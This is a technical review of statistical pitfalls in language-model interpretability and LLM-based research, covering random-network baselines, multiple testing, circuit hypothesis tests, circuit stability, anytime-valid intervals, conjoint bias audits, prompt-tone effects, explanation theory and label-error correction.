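| Part of speech of each word (BERT) | Larger effects than against random networks | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
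| Location of a place, from its name (Pythia-160M) | Z ≈ 100, even before the first layer | Z ≈ 25 in the final layers |

For the place names, the random networks kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the input. These embeddings alone account for about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates. Random layers reduce this to about 38%, and trained layers do slightly better than random ones. Most of what the probe finds is therefore already in the embeddings.

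BERT may still have learned something about sentiment despite this result. The trained network's advantage grew in the later layers, and a significance test can miss a real difference.

### The choice of null model

Different null models suit different claims. Randomising every parameter shows whether training matters at all, while randomising everything except the embeddings isolates what the layers contribute. Shuffling the labels shows whether the fitting procedure can produce the result even when the labels have no real relationship to the data. A badly chosen null model is too easy to beat. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, found that shuffling destroys the smoothness of any concept that varies gradually through space. Every concept in its data passed the shuffling test easily, so it used untrained networks and networks trained on other equations instead.

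Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this kind of check to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. A larger language model then labelled 100 features per autoencoder and used each label to judge where the feature was active. In many settings, the labels worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. The gap was wider in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that scores for such labels distinguish trained single-layer networks from random ones.

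The scores fell to near chance only in a control where each token received new random numbers every time it occurred. In an ordinary random network, the same token always starts from the same numbers, so a feature that responds to one token is easy to label. Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens, whereas features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range. Measuring how wide this range is separates trained networks from random ones better than the label scores do.

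A high score doesn't show that the features come from learned computation, even if the labels are accurate for both the trained and the random network. Heap and colleagues accept that a random network may compute something, if only by preserving the structure of its input, and that the autoencoder may describe this correctly.

### Testing 10,000 features

Suppose an analyst tests each of 10,000 features for a correlation with sentiment at the 5% level. If none is related to sentiment, about 500 will pass anyway. If 200 are related and she detects them all, about 490 of the other 9,800 will also pass, so about 71% of her findings will be false.

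The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with 10,000 features, each one needs a p-value of 0.000005 or less. This keeps the chance of even one false finding to at most 5%, but it misses many real effects. Reaching such a small p-value in the test against random networks would also take at least 199,999 of them. Twenty are enough if the analyst instead compares each feature's score with the highest score that any feature reaches in each random network.

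Another approach tolerates some false findings but limits their expected share, the false discovery rate. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, did this for the 512 most active features of an autoencoder for Pythia-70M, using sentences from film reviews. Each feature received a knockoff, an artificial variable with the same pattern of correlations but no additional information about sentiment. A regression then predicted sentiment from all 1,024 variables, and each feature's score was

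W = |feature's coefficient| − |knockoff's coefficient|.

If a feature has nothing to add, its knockoff is as likely to get the larger coefficient as the feature is. The number of knockoffs that win by a given margin therefore estimates how many useless features win by that margin. For a target rate of 10%, the analyst picks the smallest margin t for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1.

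The margin was 0.158, and 129 features passed. A feature can miss the cutoff because the sample is too small or because another feature carries the same information, so Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% carry no relevant signal doesn't follow. The guarantee also requires a good model of how the features vary together. Enkhbayar used a normal distribution, although these features are never negative and are often exactly zero.

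Even a perfect correction would not solve the problem of random networks, because a feature that responds to "terrible" really is associated with negative reviews, whether or not training produced the feature.

### Hypothesis tests for circuits

A circuit looks better than it is when researchers test it on the same prompts they used to find it. In economics, new data for a second test may be expensive or impossible to get, but researchers studying language models can usually write more prompts. In *High-Dimensional Statistics*, Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) nevertheless find that many interpretability results rest on small sets of examples, and they call for corrections when researchers screen thousands of neurons.

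Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed three strict tests for a finished circuit:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit should score higher than the full model about as often as it scores lower, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points around one half.
- **Independence.** Once the circuit is removed, the scores of the remaining network should be unrelated to those of the full model.
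- **Minimality.** Removing any connection should matter more than removing a superfluous one. To find out how much a superfluous connection matters, they added random paths to the circuit and removed connections from those.

They tested six circuits. Two came from Transformers that engineers had built by compiling a known program into parameters. The other four perform the names task, continue repeated sequences, predict variable names in code documentation, or complete a phrase such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

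| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Repeated sequences (small model) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Variable names (small model) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Names task (GPT-2 small) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year (GPT-2 small) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

These failures are less serious than they look, because an approximate explanation will fail any exact test if there are enough prompts. It therefore helps to know the size of the discrepancy as well. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the names circuit, and about half of those in the years circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

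A pass can be misleading too. In the first two tests, a circuit passes unless there is strong enough evidence against it, so a faulty circuit is more likely to pass when the sample is small. If a circuit scores lower than the model on 8 of 10 prompts, p is about 0.18 and the circuit passes the equivalence test. If it scored lower on 800 of 1,000, it would clearly fail. Medical researchers who want to show that two drugs are equivalent do the reverse and assume a difference until the data rule it out. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often their tests would miss a faulty circuit.

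They also found that the names circuit and the circuit for years were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Replacing the whole model's activations did less damage than replacing only the circuit's when the new values came from altered prompts, but not when they were zeros.

### How much circuits change between samples

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) studied whether repeating a search finds the same circuit. They used edge attribution patching on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, with the names task, the years task and a noun-verb agreement task. For a bootstrap, they drew 100 datasets from the original prompts, with replacement, and ran the search on each. They also tried new datasets of the same kind and, for two of the tasks, paraphrased prompts.

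The overlap of two circuits (the Jaccard index) is the number of connections they share divided by the number that occur in either. If both have 20 connections, an overlap of 0.56 means they share about 14.

| What changed | Average overlap | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled (bootstrap) | 0.56 | 44% |
| New datasets | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

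Resampling the old prompts changes the circuits more than using new ones does, which is odd because the bootstrap is supposed to imitate new samples. On average, a resample leaves out about 37% of the original prompts and repeats others, and a search with a sharp cutoff may be very sensitive to this. If the datasets were of similar size, 0.79 may be the better guide to sampling error. The paper tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. The average circuit in the study doesn't meet this standard.

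The researchers also computed the exact effects of connections in GPT-2 for individual prompts. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean, and with the faster approximation it often exceeded the mean. They conclude that a connection's effect is a volatile random variable rather than a fixed property. Economists would call this variation heterogeneity, which differs from uncertainty about the average. With a standard deviation of half the mean and 100 prompts, the standard error of the average effect is only 5% of the mean. Much of the instability probably arises later, when the method keeps only the connections above a cutoff, so a tiny change in a score can add or remove a connection. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the changing circuits may contain a stable core.

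Changing the method's settings had a much larger effect. In the task with years, two settings gave circuits for Llama with 28 and 10 connections. The circuits disagreed with the model about equally often, on 19% and 20% of prompts, but shared only three connections (an overlap of 0.086). One setting used average activations and summed the effects across prompts, while the other used activations from altered prompts and took the median effect. A standard error for either circuit would not account for this difference, because the two settings estimate different quantities. Economists usually deal with this problem by reporting results under several defensible specifications, and Méloux and colleagues recommend a similar sensitivity analysis for circuits.

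### Intervals that allow for checking along the way

Researchers often check results as they come in and stop collecting data when the results look convincing. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only if the sample size doesn't depend on the results. With five evenly spaced checks, the chance that the interval excludes the true value at least once is about 14%, and with unlimited checks it will eventually exclude it.

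Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, offers a remedy. The analyst first states the estimand,

θ = E[ Y(X, I) ],

where X is a prompt from a stated distribution, I is an intervention from a stated distribution, and Y is a score between 0 and 1. For activation patching, the score is the share of the model's normal preference that a patch restores after someone has altered the prompt:

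Y = (patched − altered) / (normal − altered).

The method counts values below 0 as 0 and values above 1 as 1, which changes the estimand. For example, restorations of 60% and 140% average 100%, but the method counts the 140% as 100%, so the average becomes 80%.

The analyst then computes a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with at least a 95% probability that every one of them contains θ. She can therefore check the results after every prompt and stop whenever she likes. A simple version assumes that the scores vary as much as possible. After 2,000 prompts, its margin of error is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for a similar interval that allows her to check only once.

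A more efficient version uses imaginary bets. For each candidate value m, a gambler starts with $1 and bets that the scores will differ from m on average, so that the capital after n prompts is

Kₙ(m) = Π (1 + λₜ(Yₜ − m)),

where λₜ is the size and direction of the bet, chosen before seeing the score Yₜ. If m is the true value, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. The interval contains every m against which the gambler has not yet reached $20. When the scores vary little, wrong values drop out quickly.

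Asiaee tested circuits of 3 to 13 heads for the names task in GPT-2 small. With betting, it took 102 prompts to show that the 13-head circuit restores at least 90% of the preference, compared with 1,875 for the simple version. For a small network that recognises handwritten digits, betting took 64 tests instead of 1,141 to show a similar claim about a compressed copy of the network. Across the experiments, betting reduced the number of tests by a factor of 10 to 30.

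That saving is relative to a very cautious method. For yes-or-no scores, an ordinary exact test with a fixed sample can show a success rate above 90% after 29 successes in a row, because 0.9²⁹ is below 0.05. Unlike such a test, betting lets the analyst stop at any time, but it doesn't need fewer runs.

A researcher who compares several circuits and reports the best one still has to correct for the number of candidates. Asiaee suggests dividing the permitted error among them.

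### Narrow intervals around the wrong quantity

The compressed digit network kept 256 of 512 units in one layer. Its fidelity was 0.99 when the test replaced each of these units with a 10% probability, and 0.69 when the probability was 50%. Both estimates can be arbitrarily precise, but neither probability is the correct one. Reporting only 0.99, even with a narrow confidence interval, would mislead readers about how well the compressed network matches the original.

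On GPT-2, the method certified that a circuit of three heads restores at least 90% of the preference almost as quickly as it certified this for the circuit of 13 heads. Passing this threshold therefore doesn't show which circuit is the mechanism. Asiaee says the method addresses estimation, not identification.

He and colleagues connect the two problems with a formula. Let D* be the information that one trial provides, on average, for telling the true mechanism apart from the most similar mechanism that would make the claim false, assuming the best allocation of trials. Any procedure that is sure to confirm a true claim eventually, and wrongly confirms a false one with a probability of at most α, needs on average at least

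log(1/α) / D*

trials. Suppose the claim is that patching a certain set of heads changes the answer as intended on more than 90% of prompts. If the true rate is 95%, the minimum at α = 0.05 is about 180 prompts. If it is 91%, the minimum is about 5,200. He and colleagues found that simply taking the rates from 100 prompts at face value led to the acceptance of 38% of false claims close to the threshold.

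If a mechanism that contradicts the claim would produce the same data, D* is zero and no number of trials is enough. He and colleagues constructed two small networks with different internal connections but identical outputs for every input at the relevant delay. Input-output data at that delay cannot distinguish them, but recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

They also predicted how much testing would be needed to confirm 223 claims about circuits in language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. They confirmed 220, and for about nine in ten of these the amount of testing fell within the predicted range. They established that the smallest sufficient set contains exactly two heads in one model and exactly three in another. These claims about size are easier to confirm than a claim that two particular heads are *the* mechanism, because they remain true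 even if several different sets of that size are sufficient.

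## Does a coefficient mean the same thing for a language model?

Suppose an economist estimates that a degree raises wages by 10%, and an analyst estimates that a degree raises the score a language model gives an application letter by 10 points. Both use least squares and get narrow confidence intervals. The analyst has better grounds for calling her estimate causal, but she will find it harder to say exactly what raises the score, and for which letters.

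| | Economist studying wages | Analyst studying a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Both outcomes for one case | Never sees both | Can run both versions of a letter |
| Confounding | Needs an experiment or untestable assumptions | Can remove it by choosing the texts |
| Variables | Usually come with the data, as in a survey | Has to define them from the text |
| The treatment | Somewhat vague ("a degree") | Often very vague ("politeness") |
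| Population | Workers who exist | Prompts that she selects or invents |
| Stability | Labour markets mostly change slowly | A new model version can change the result overnight |

### An experiment no labour economist could run

In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 18 models to rate fictional applicants for a loan, a job interview and a flat on a scale from 0 to 100. The prompts varied gender, race, age, citizenship and education, with two values for each, giving 32 profiles. Each model rated every profile ten times in each setting. All other details stayed the same. For example, every job applicant had eight years of relevant experience.

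Every combination of attributes occurs equally often, so confounding cannot arise. The regression coefficient for education is therefore the average difference between profiles that match on everything else. A degree added 1.54 points for the loan (95% interval 0.66 to 2.42), 2.13 for the job and 1.22 for the flat.

These are causal effects, but they are easy to overinterpret. The prompts use the phrase "an undergraduate degree or higher", which covers everything from a bachelor's degree to a doctorate. The averages also hide differences between models. All 18 favoured degree holders for the job, but only 12 did so for the flat, and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite rated prospective tenants with a degree lower. The job ratings averaged 94.7, and 14% were exactly 100, which left little room for a degree to raise them. A less impressive applicant might gain more than 2.13 points from a degree.

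### One model, several average effects

Suppose a model gives every letter 50 points and adds 20 if the applicant has both a degree and experience. Survey researchers would summarise the role of the degree by its average marginal component effect. As *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it, one changes a single attribute, holds the others fixed, and averages the result over the distribution of those others:

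AMCE = Σ π(a) [ Y(degree, a) − Y(no degree, a) ].

Here a stands for the applicant's other attributes, π(a) for how common they are, and Y for the average score. If half the applicants have experience, the effect is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 points. If only a fifth do, it is 0.2 × 20 = 4 points. An analyst who gave every applicant eight years of experience, as Chupilkin did, would report 20 points for the same model, and all three numbers would be correct.

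If the analyst uses existing letters instead of designing them, the coefficient can differ from all three. Suppose half the applicants have experience, and 90% of these have a degree, compared with 50% of the others. A regression of the score on degree and experience gives a coefficient of about 5.3 for the degree, although the average effect is 10. The coefficient is lower because least squares gives more weight to groups with a more even mix of applicants with and without degrees. Here that is the group without experience, where a degree doesn't change the score.

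Economists have the same problem when a training programme works in one city and fails in another, but each city has a real share of experienced workers, whereas the analyst of a language model often makes up the mix of prompts. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* combined 10,800 invented freelancer profiles with 16 project descriptions. A third of the profiles have a European woman's name, a third a European man's and a third an Arabic man's. On the platform the study imitated, about 90% of freelancers in this occupation have male first names. The researchers accept this mismatch because it lets them isolate each attribute. But they also found that signals of competence carry different weights for different demographic groups, so a coefficient averaged over their profiles may not hold for the platform's actual users.

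*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) deals with this by requiring the analyst to state a target distribution for the rest of the text, which is part of the estimand. When there are only a few groups, it is simpler to report the effect for each one. For example, if a degree adds 20 points for applicants with experience and nothing for those without, readers can work out the average effect for any mix of applicants.

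### Many ways to be polite

A treatment effect also presupposes one definite treatment. According to the epidemiology paper *Extending the sufficient component cause model*, this assumption fails when a treatment has several versions with different effects. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of starting to breastfeed. Some mothers stop early, others continue for months, and some also use formula. The baby's weight at three months may depend on these differences.

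Politeness can be worded in far more ways. Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, asked GPT-4o 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones. It got 80.8% right when the wording was very polite and 84.8% when it was very rude. Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, added opening phrases from that study to 1,446 questions and tested three other models. One polite version began "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and its rude counterpart began "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" Rudeness generally lowered accuracy in this second study, but the effect was statistically significant only in some humanities subjects, for GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout, and it mostly lost significance when the subjects were combined.

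Part of the disagreement may be noise, since a four-point gap on 50 questions is a difference of two questions. On 570 questions, *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-4o was 88.6% accurate with sycophantic wording, 88.5% with very polite wording and 88.7% with polite wording. The studies also measure different things. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) rated the quality of answers from five models in three languages, and found that courteous or direct prompts worked best in English, deferential ones in Hindi and assertive ones in Spanish.

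Besides being rude, "You poor creature" also questions whether the model can solve the problem. A curt "Just answer" would be rude without questioning that. An analyst can avoid the ambiguity by defining the treatment as one exact sentence, but then her result applies only to that sentence. Or she can draw many wordings from a stated collection and report both the average effect and how much it varies. The average then depends on the collection, just as the effect of a degree depends on the mix of applicants.

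Randomising the texts doesn't solve this problem. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) gives the example of an experiment where people read randomly assigned descriptions of political candidates. To estimate the effect of military service, the researcher needs a rule for classifying each description by whether it mentions service. Descriptions that do may also include more about leadership, and randomly assigning whole descriptions doesn't remove that difference. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) distinguishes the effect of a feature from the effect of assigning its label, because assigning the label may also change the text in other ways. Rewrites meant to change one concept at a time have the same problem when they change other concepts too.

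The model may also change. *Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2025), a paper on how economists should use such models, cites a test in which the same prompts gave GPT-4o different results from month to month, although OpenAI had announced no change. Researchers who use a model through a company's interface therefore need to report when they estimated a coefficient. If they download the weights instead, they can at least repeat their own experiment.

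### What a regression tells a decision maker

Suppose the analyst has settled all this and has a regression that summarises the model. In *Explaining Models*, a work of economic theory, Yang, Yoder and Zentefis (2025) ask how much such a summary helps someone who has to make a decision and cannot understand the model itself. Their answer depends on whether the person cares about the average case or the worst case.

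In their setup, a true model f turns inputs x into outputs y = f(x). The decision maker knows how common each input is and picks one action a for all of them. For the first result, her payoff must be separable:

u(x, y, a) = w₀(a) + x·w₁(a) + y·w₂(a).

This means that, for any given action, an extra unit of output is worth the same whatever the input. She sees only an explanation from a limited family, such as all linear equations in x. An *explainer* is a rule that picks the explanation. It must leave unchanged any model already in the family, and it must be linear, so that the explanation of a mixture of two models is the same mixture of their explanations.

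Yang and colleagues prove that a least-squares explanation is as good as understanding the model if she cares about her average payoff. For example, if the model gives 50 points plus 20 for having both a degree and experience, and all four kinds of applicant are equally common, the regression is 45 + 10 × degree + 10 × experience.

| Applicant | Actual score | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 45 |
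| Degree only | 50 | 55 |
| Experience only | 50 | 55 |
| Both | 70 | 65 |
| **Average** | 55 | 55 |

Suppose the employer interviews each applicant with a probability equal to the score, so 50 points means a 50% chance. The employer has to choose between an agency that charges per interview and an interviewer on a fixed salary. For this decision it needs only the expected number of interviews, which is 55 per 100 letters. The regression predicts this number correctly even though it is wrong about every applicant, because the errors of a least-squares regression with an intercept average zero.

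The theorem supports coefficients less than it seems to, since the number 55 alone would have served the employer just as well. Least squares does preserve somewhat more than the theorem needs, because it also gets the average right within each of the two groups defined by any yes-or-no variable in the equation. Degree holders, for instance, average 60 in both columns. But it doesn't guarantee the right average for combinations of variables, and an employer interested in experienced degree holders will read 65 instead of 70.

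### Why explanations fail in the worst case

A regulator may care more about the lowest score that any applicant could receive. Yang and colleagues prove that if any bounded function could be the true model, the regulator's worst case is the same with any explanation as with none.

The proof works because an explanation consists of finitely many numbers, while the model has an output for each of infinitely many inputs. Given any explanation, we can pick one input, from all but finitely many, and any output for it, and some model will fit the explanation exactly and give that output. In least squares, for example, suppose income varies continuously and we change the model's output at only one exact income. That income has probability zero, so no average changes, and neither do the coefficients computed from those averages. Adding squares, cubes and higher powers to the equation doesn't help,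 because the list of coefficients is still finite.

Two further theorems show that the positive result about averages is fragile. If the decision maker is unsure how common each input is, and the input distributions she considers possible vary in more dimensions than the family of explanations has, every explanation is again useless to her in the worst case. A regression computed on a slightly different distribution from the one she cares about can also lose all its guaranteed value.

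### Do the theorems apply to language models?

The separable payoff suits costs that add up, such as interviews. It fails when the employer invites everyone who scores above 52. According to the regression, three of the four kinds of applicant would get an interview, but only one does. The analyst can fix this by running a new regression with "invited or not" as the output, so she needs to know the decision before she fits the equation.

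The assumption of a known distribution is more doubtful. An employer can sample last year's letters, but applicants who learn what the model rewards will write different ones. But the theorem about slightly wrong distributions overstates the problem for a scoring model. Its proof moves a little probability onto a few special inputs, which can cause unlimited error only because the theorem sets no common limit on outputs. If all scores lie between 0 and 100, moving 1% of the probability changes the average by at most one point. A random sample of 10,000 letters estimates the average with a standard error of at most half a point, but this guarantee doesn't apply to prompts that an analyst picked by hand.

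The worst-case theorem also assumes continuous numerical inputs, whereas a prompt is a sequence of tokens with a maximum length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. In the study that ran all 8,192 prompts for "3+2=", an analyst can find the lowest score by checking every one. She could not find it from the regression's 18 coefficients alone, because they leave the 8,192 outputs free to vary in 8,174 independent ways. With free text there are too many prompts to check, and the situation is much closer to the one in the theorem.

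The proof covers only linear explainers. These include least squares and, according to Yang and colleagues, most explainers used in practice, such as LIME and SHAP. Regressions with a LASSO penalty are not linear in this sense, and a model's own stated reasons and circuits need not be. Falling outside the proof does not make an explanation trustworthy in the worst case, since a paragraph of text also leaves nearly all of the model's outputs undetermined.

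The most important assumption is that any bounded function could be the true model. Yang and colleagues stress that theory can rule some functions out. If we knew that more experience never lowers a score, other things equal, we could find the lowest score by looking only at applicants with no experience. Economists often know such constraints, or at least argue for them. Few are known for language models, and the finding that "Pretend you're a math expert" lowers GPT-OSS-20B's score on a simple sum is a reason not to assume them.

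Another option is to examine the model directly. *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) proposes searching a stated set of inputs for the largest gap between a model and a trusted reference model. This can give a guarantee for that set, but the guarantee comes from examining the model, not from reading a summary of it. Yang and colleagues themselves suggest telling the regulator which action is best instead of providing an explanation. Someone would still have to find the worst case to make that recommendation, and would have to know what the regulator values. The person who explains a model may also have interests of her own. The related *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021) studies this problem for an overseer who sees only a simple description of an algorithm that someone else chose.

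### A regression with 10,000 coefficients

So far the regression has been short enough to read. In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) ask whether the coefficients of a linear regression with 10,000 variables explain it. They require an explanation to be accurate, understandable to its audience and suited to its purpose. They also distinguish *structural coverage*, which means explaining every part, from *compositional coverage*, which means explaining how the parts combine.

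With five variables, both are easy. Each coefficient shows what its variable contributes, and the contributions add up. With 10,000 variables, structural coverage is still easy, but an audience told that all 10,000 contributions add up learns only that the model is linear. A better account would sort the variables into meaningful groups and explain the groups. Merry and colleagues do this for a model of heart disease risk used in about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices, whose 12 predictors fall into groups such as demographics and biomarkers. Ten thousand arbitrary variables may not fall into meaningful groups.

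This matters for any plan to explain a language model by regressing its outputs on thousands of features from a sparse autoencoder. Even if the regression fit perfectly, nobody would understand it, just as nobody understands the language model.

An economist might answer that she often runs regressions with thousands of coefficients, such as one for every firm, and interprets only the one she cares about. She includes the rest to hold other things constant. That is a fair reply when the question is narrow. For example, one coefficient out of 10,000 may be enough to tell whether a lender's model penalises women, provided that no other variable stands in for gender. Merry and colleagues' argument applies to the claim that the whole model is explained, which economists seldom make about a wage regression.

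### Effects on the score and effects in the world

An economist who finds that a degree raises wages has learned about the labour market, but an analyst who finds that a degree raises a model's score by 20 points has learned about the model. The finding doesn't show whether degree holders do the job better, and the model may be wrong about that. Merry and colleagues point out that a complete and valid explanation of a model can be entirely specious about the real world.

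In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that business researchers increasingly use explanations of a predictive model to draw conclusions about the data. A researcher might train a model to predict which customers leave, see that it relies heavily on the number of complaints, and conclude that complaints drive customers away. But bad service may be the real cause, and the model may use complaints only because they go together with it.

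Chupilkin notes that whether unequal ratings reduce access to jobs or housing depends on how people use them. If an employer interviews everyone who scores above 80, a two-point difference will rarely matter to applicants who score around 95, but if it interviews only the top few of several hundred such applicants, two points may decide most cases.

### Using a model without explaining it

Ludwig and colleagues propose that economists who want to learn about the world treat the language model as a black box, without trying to explain it, and ask what must be true of its outputs for a study that uses them to be valid. The January 2025 version of their paper compares econometrics to a contract that lists the assumptions behind each reading of a coefficient. They want similar contracts for language models that don't depend on how the models work, which changes all the time. This resembles the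 proposal that interpretability papers disclose their assumptions.

The first contract covers prediction, for example forecasting from a bill's description whether it will pass a chamber of Congress. It requires no *training leakage*, meaning that the model did not see the test cases in training. Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o the first half of each of 10,000 bill descriptions from 1973 to 2016, and it completed 344 of them word for word. It still completed 330 when told to ignore everything after the bill's introduction.

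They also report that GPT-4o correctly predicted the outcome of 91.2% of House bills and 92.5% of Senate bills, and attribute this to leakage. The accuracy is weak evidence of leakage because only 7.4% of the House bills and 6.0% of the Senate bills passed, so predicting failure every time would have been right more often. The memorised descriptions are much better evidence. A safe remedy is to use a model with published weights and test it only on texts written after the weights were released.

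The second contract covers measurement. Suppose an economist wants to know whether degree holders write more polite letters, and has a model label 5,000 letters because reading them all would take too long. The model's labels contain errors, and what matters is whether the errors are related to having a degree. If V is the correct label, V̂ the model's label and W the variable of interest, then regressing V̂ on W gives

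β = β* + λ,

where β* is the coefficient with correct labels and λ is the coefficient from regressing the error V̂ − V on W. A high accuracy doesn't make λ zero.

So the economist reads a random sample of 250 letters herself. Say the model labels 70% of degree holders' letters polite and 50% of the others, a difference of 20 percentage points. In her sample, the model overstates the share of polite letters by 12 points for degree holders and by 2 for the others. Her estimate of λ is therefore 12 − 2 = 10 points, and the corrected difference is 20 − 10 = 10 points.

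Ludwig and colleagues show that the correction is needed. They had five OpenAI models label financial headlines as good or bad news, with nine prompts each, and regressed the companies' later stock returns on the labels. Changing only the model or the prompt could reverse the sign of the coefficient. In simulations with the bills, whose topics trained people had already recorded, uncorrected estimates were often badly biased. Corrected estimates were nearly unbiased when 250 of the 5,000 bills were hand-labelled, and results were similar with 125. The corrected estimates were also more precise than estimates from the hand-labelled bills alone. Newer models probably make fewer errors than the ones tested, but researchers still need a validation sample to check whether the remaining errors are related to the variable of interest.

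The method gives a trustworthy number about letters or bills but doesn't make the model any less opaque. It can't help a rejected applicant learn why her score was low or a developer learn which component to change. The correction is also unnecessary for the outcome in an audit like Chupilkin's, because the model's rating is itself what is being studied, not a stand-in for something else.

Research on explanations does need this correction wherever one language model labels another's output. For example, Young's two classifiers gave different rates for how often models acknowledge a hint. Researchers could correct both rates by having people label a few hundred of the same texts, chosen at random. The corrected rates should then agree, apart from sampling error, as long as those people use the same definition of an acknowledgement.
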